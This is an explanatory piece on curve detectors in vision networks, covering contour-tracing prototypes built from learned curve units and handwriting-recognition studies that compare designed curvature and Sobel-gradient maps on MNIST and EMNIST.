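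If combing comes from spokes and clock marks, a network trained on drawings of plain curves should not develop it, but it might still appear there if it comes from the circuit. In that case, it might also appear in the handwritten curve circuit, even though nobody put it in deliberately, provided that circuit includes the same inhibition between edges. No one seems to know whether combing persists in networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

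### Tracing curves with learned units

The same researchers tried using the curve family to highlight the contours in a picture. Their first prototype visualised the attribution to the curve units, much as they had done to check the photographs for 3b:379. They judged that it picked out lines and curves clearly, but combing caused it to draw unwanted lines at right angles to the contours. They thought editing the circuit might remove these lines.

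A second prototype produced equations instead of pixels. It represented a contour as a spline, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few adjustable numbers. Since one can compute how each number affects the network's responses, gradient ascent can move the spline into place just as feature visualisation adjusts an image.

They then extended the method to trace one kind of object, butterflies. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few groups of units that tend to be active together. It found a group that responded to butterflies in general across many photographs of them. With this group and the splines, the program could find a butterfly in a new photograph and fit curves to it. This is a practical advantage of taking the curve detector from a network that also recognises objects, because a designed curve operator has no information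 about butterflies.

The researchers did not claim to have a competitive tracing algorithm. They did not compare their prototypes in detail with the best existing methods, and they thought classical algorithms tuned for the task would probably do better. The prototypes show that curve units contain usable information about where contours lie, but not how accurately the units locate them.

### Recognising handwriting with designed maps

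Nouri studied the usefulness of designed features by giving them to a small network and training it only to combine them. For each 28×28 image of a handwritten character, the program computes three maps: the size of the curvature, its sign, and the direction of the gradient. The paper prints the curvature formula for a pen stroke traced over time, but the program computes the five brightness derivatives that the isophote formula uses. The maps' 2,352 numbers are the input to a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit receives every number from the layer below and no filter slides across the image.

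In a companion study, *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), Nouri used only two maps, Ix and Iy, computed with small fixed filters called Sobel operators.

| Input and network | MNIST digits | EMNIST letters |
|---|---|---|
| curvature and orientation maps, perceptron | 97.1% | 89.4% |
| Ix and Iy maps, perceptron | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| small convolutional network | 99.2% | 94.1% |

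The designed maps clearly preserve much of what distinguishes one character from another, but it isn't clear that curvature is the reason. The simpler maps gave about half as many errors on digits, and neither study tested the same perceptron on plain pixels. The curvature study also didn't remove its maps one at a time, so the direction of the gradient may account for most of the 97%.

The rows can be compared only roughly, because the two perceptrons have different numbers of layers and the studies give different sizes for the letter collection (145,600 and 103,600 images). Nouri also pooled the official training and test images and split them again, so the scores are not directly comparable with other published results. Assembled filters can do very well on digits. On the official MNIST split, Azzopardi and Petkov reached 99.48% by combining 4,000 COSFIRE filters with a simple classifier.

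Two details may have made the curvature maps less effective. Nouri divided each map of curvature sizes by its largest value, so one spike at the end of a stroke could make every real curve look almost straight. The direction map also has an artificial jump, because directions of 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart but become 0.997 and 0.003. Nouri suggests replacing the angle with its sine and cosine.

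With the Ix and Iy maps, the perceptron confused I and L 408 times, about a quarter of its errors on letters, and G and Q another 176 times. These pairs often differ only in a short stroke or in how a stroke ends, so features that signal line endings might help more than additional information about curvature.

Handwritten characters avoid most of what makes curves hard to detect in photographs. The strokes have strong contrast, and there is no colour or background clutter. The loops are also small, which makes their curvature much easier to distinguish from rounding errors. A loop with a radius of 7 pixels has a curvature of 0.14, more than eight times that of the arcs the 3b units prefer. Nouri did not formally test the maps with strong rotation, blur or distortion. The task also does not require correct curvature values, because the perceptron can learn from any pattern that recurs reliably,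 even a spike in the wrong place.

A more direct comparison would test learned curve units on the same task. Enlarging the characters eightfold would make them 224 pixels wide, the size at which each unit in 3b produces a 28×28 map. A loop with a radius of 7 pixels would then have a radius of 56. A researcher could train the same perceptron on the maps of the ten curve units, then on the maps of ten other units from the same branch, to see how much of the accuracy depends on curves.
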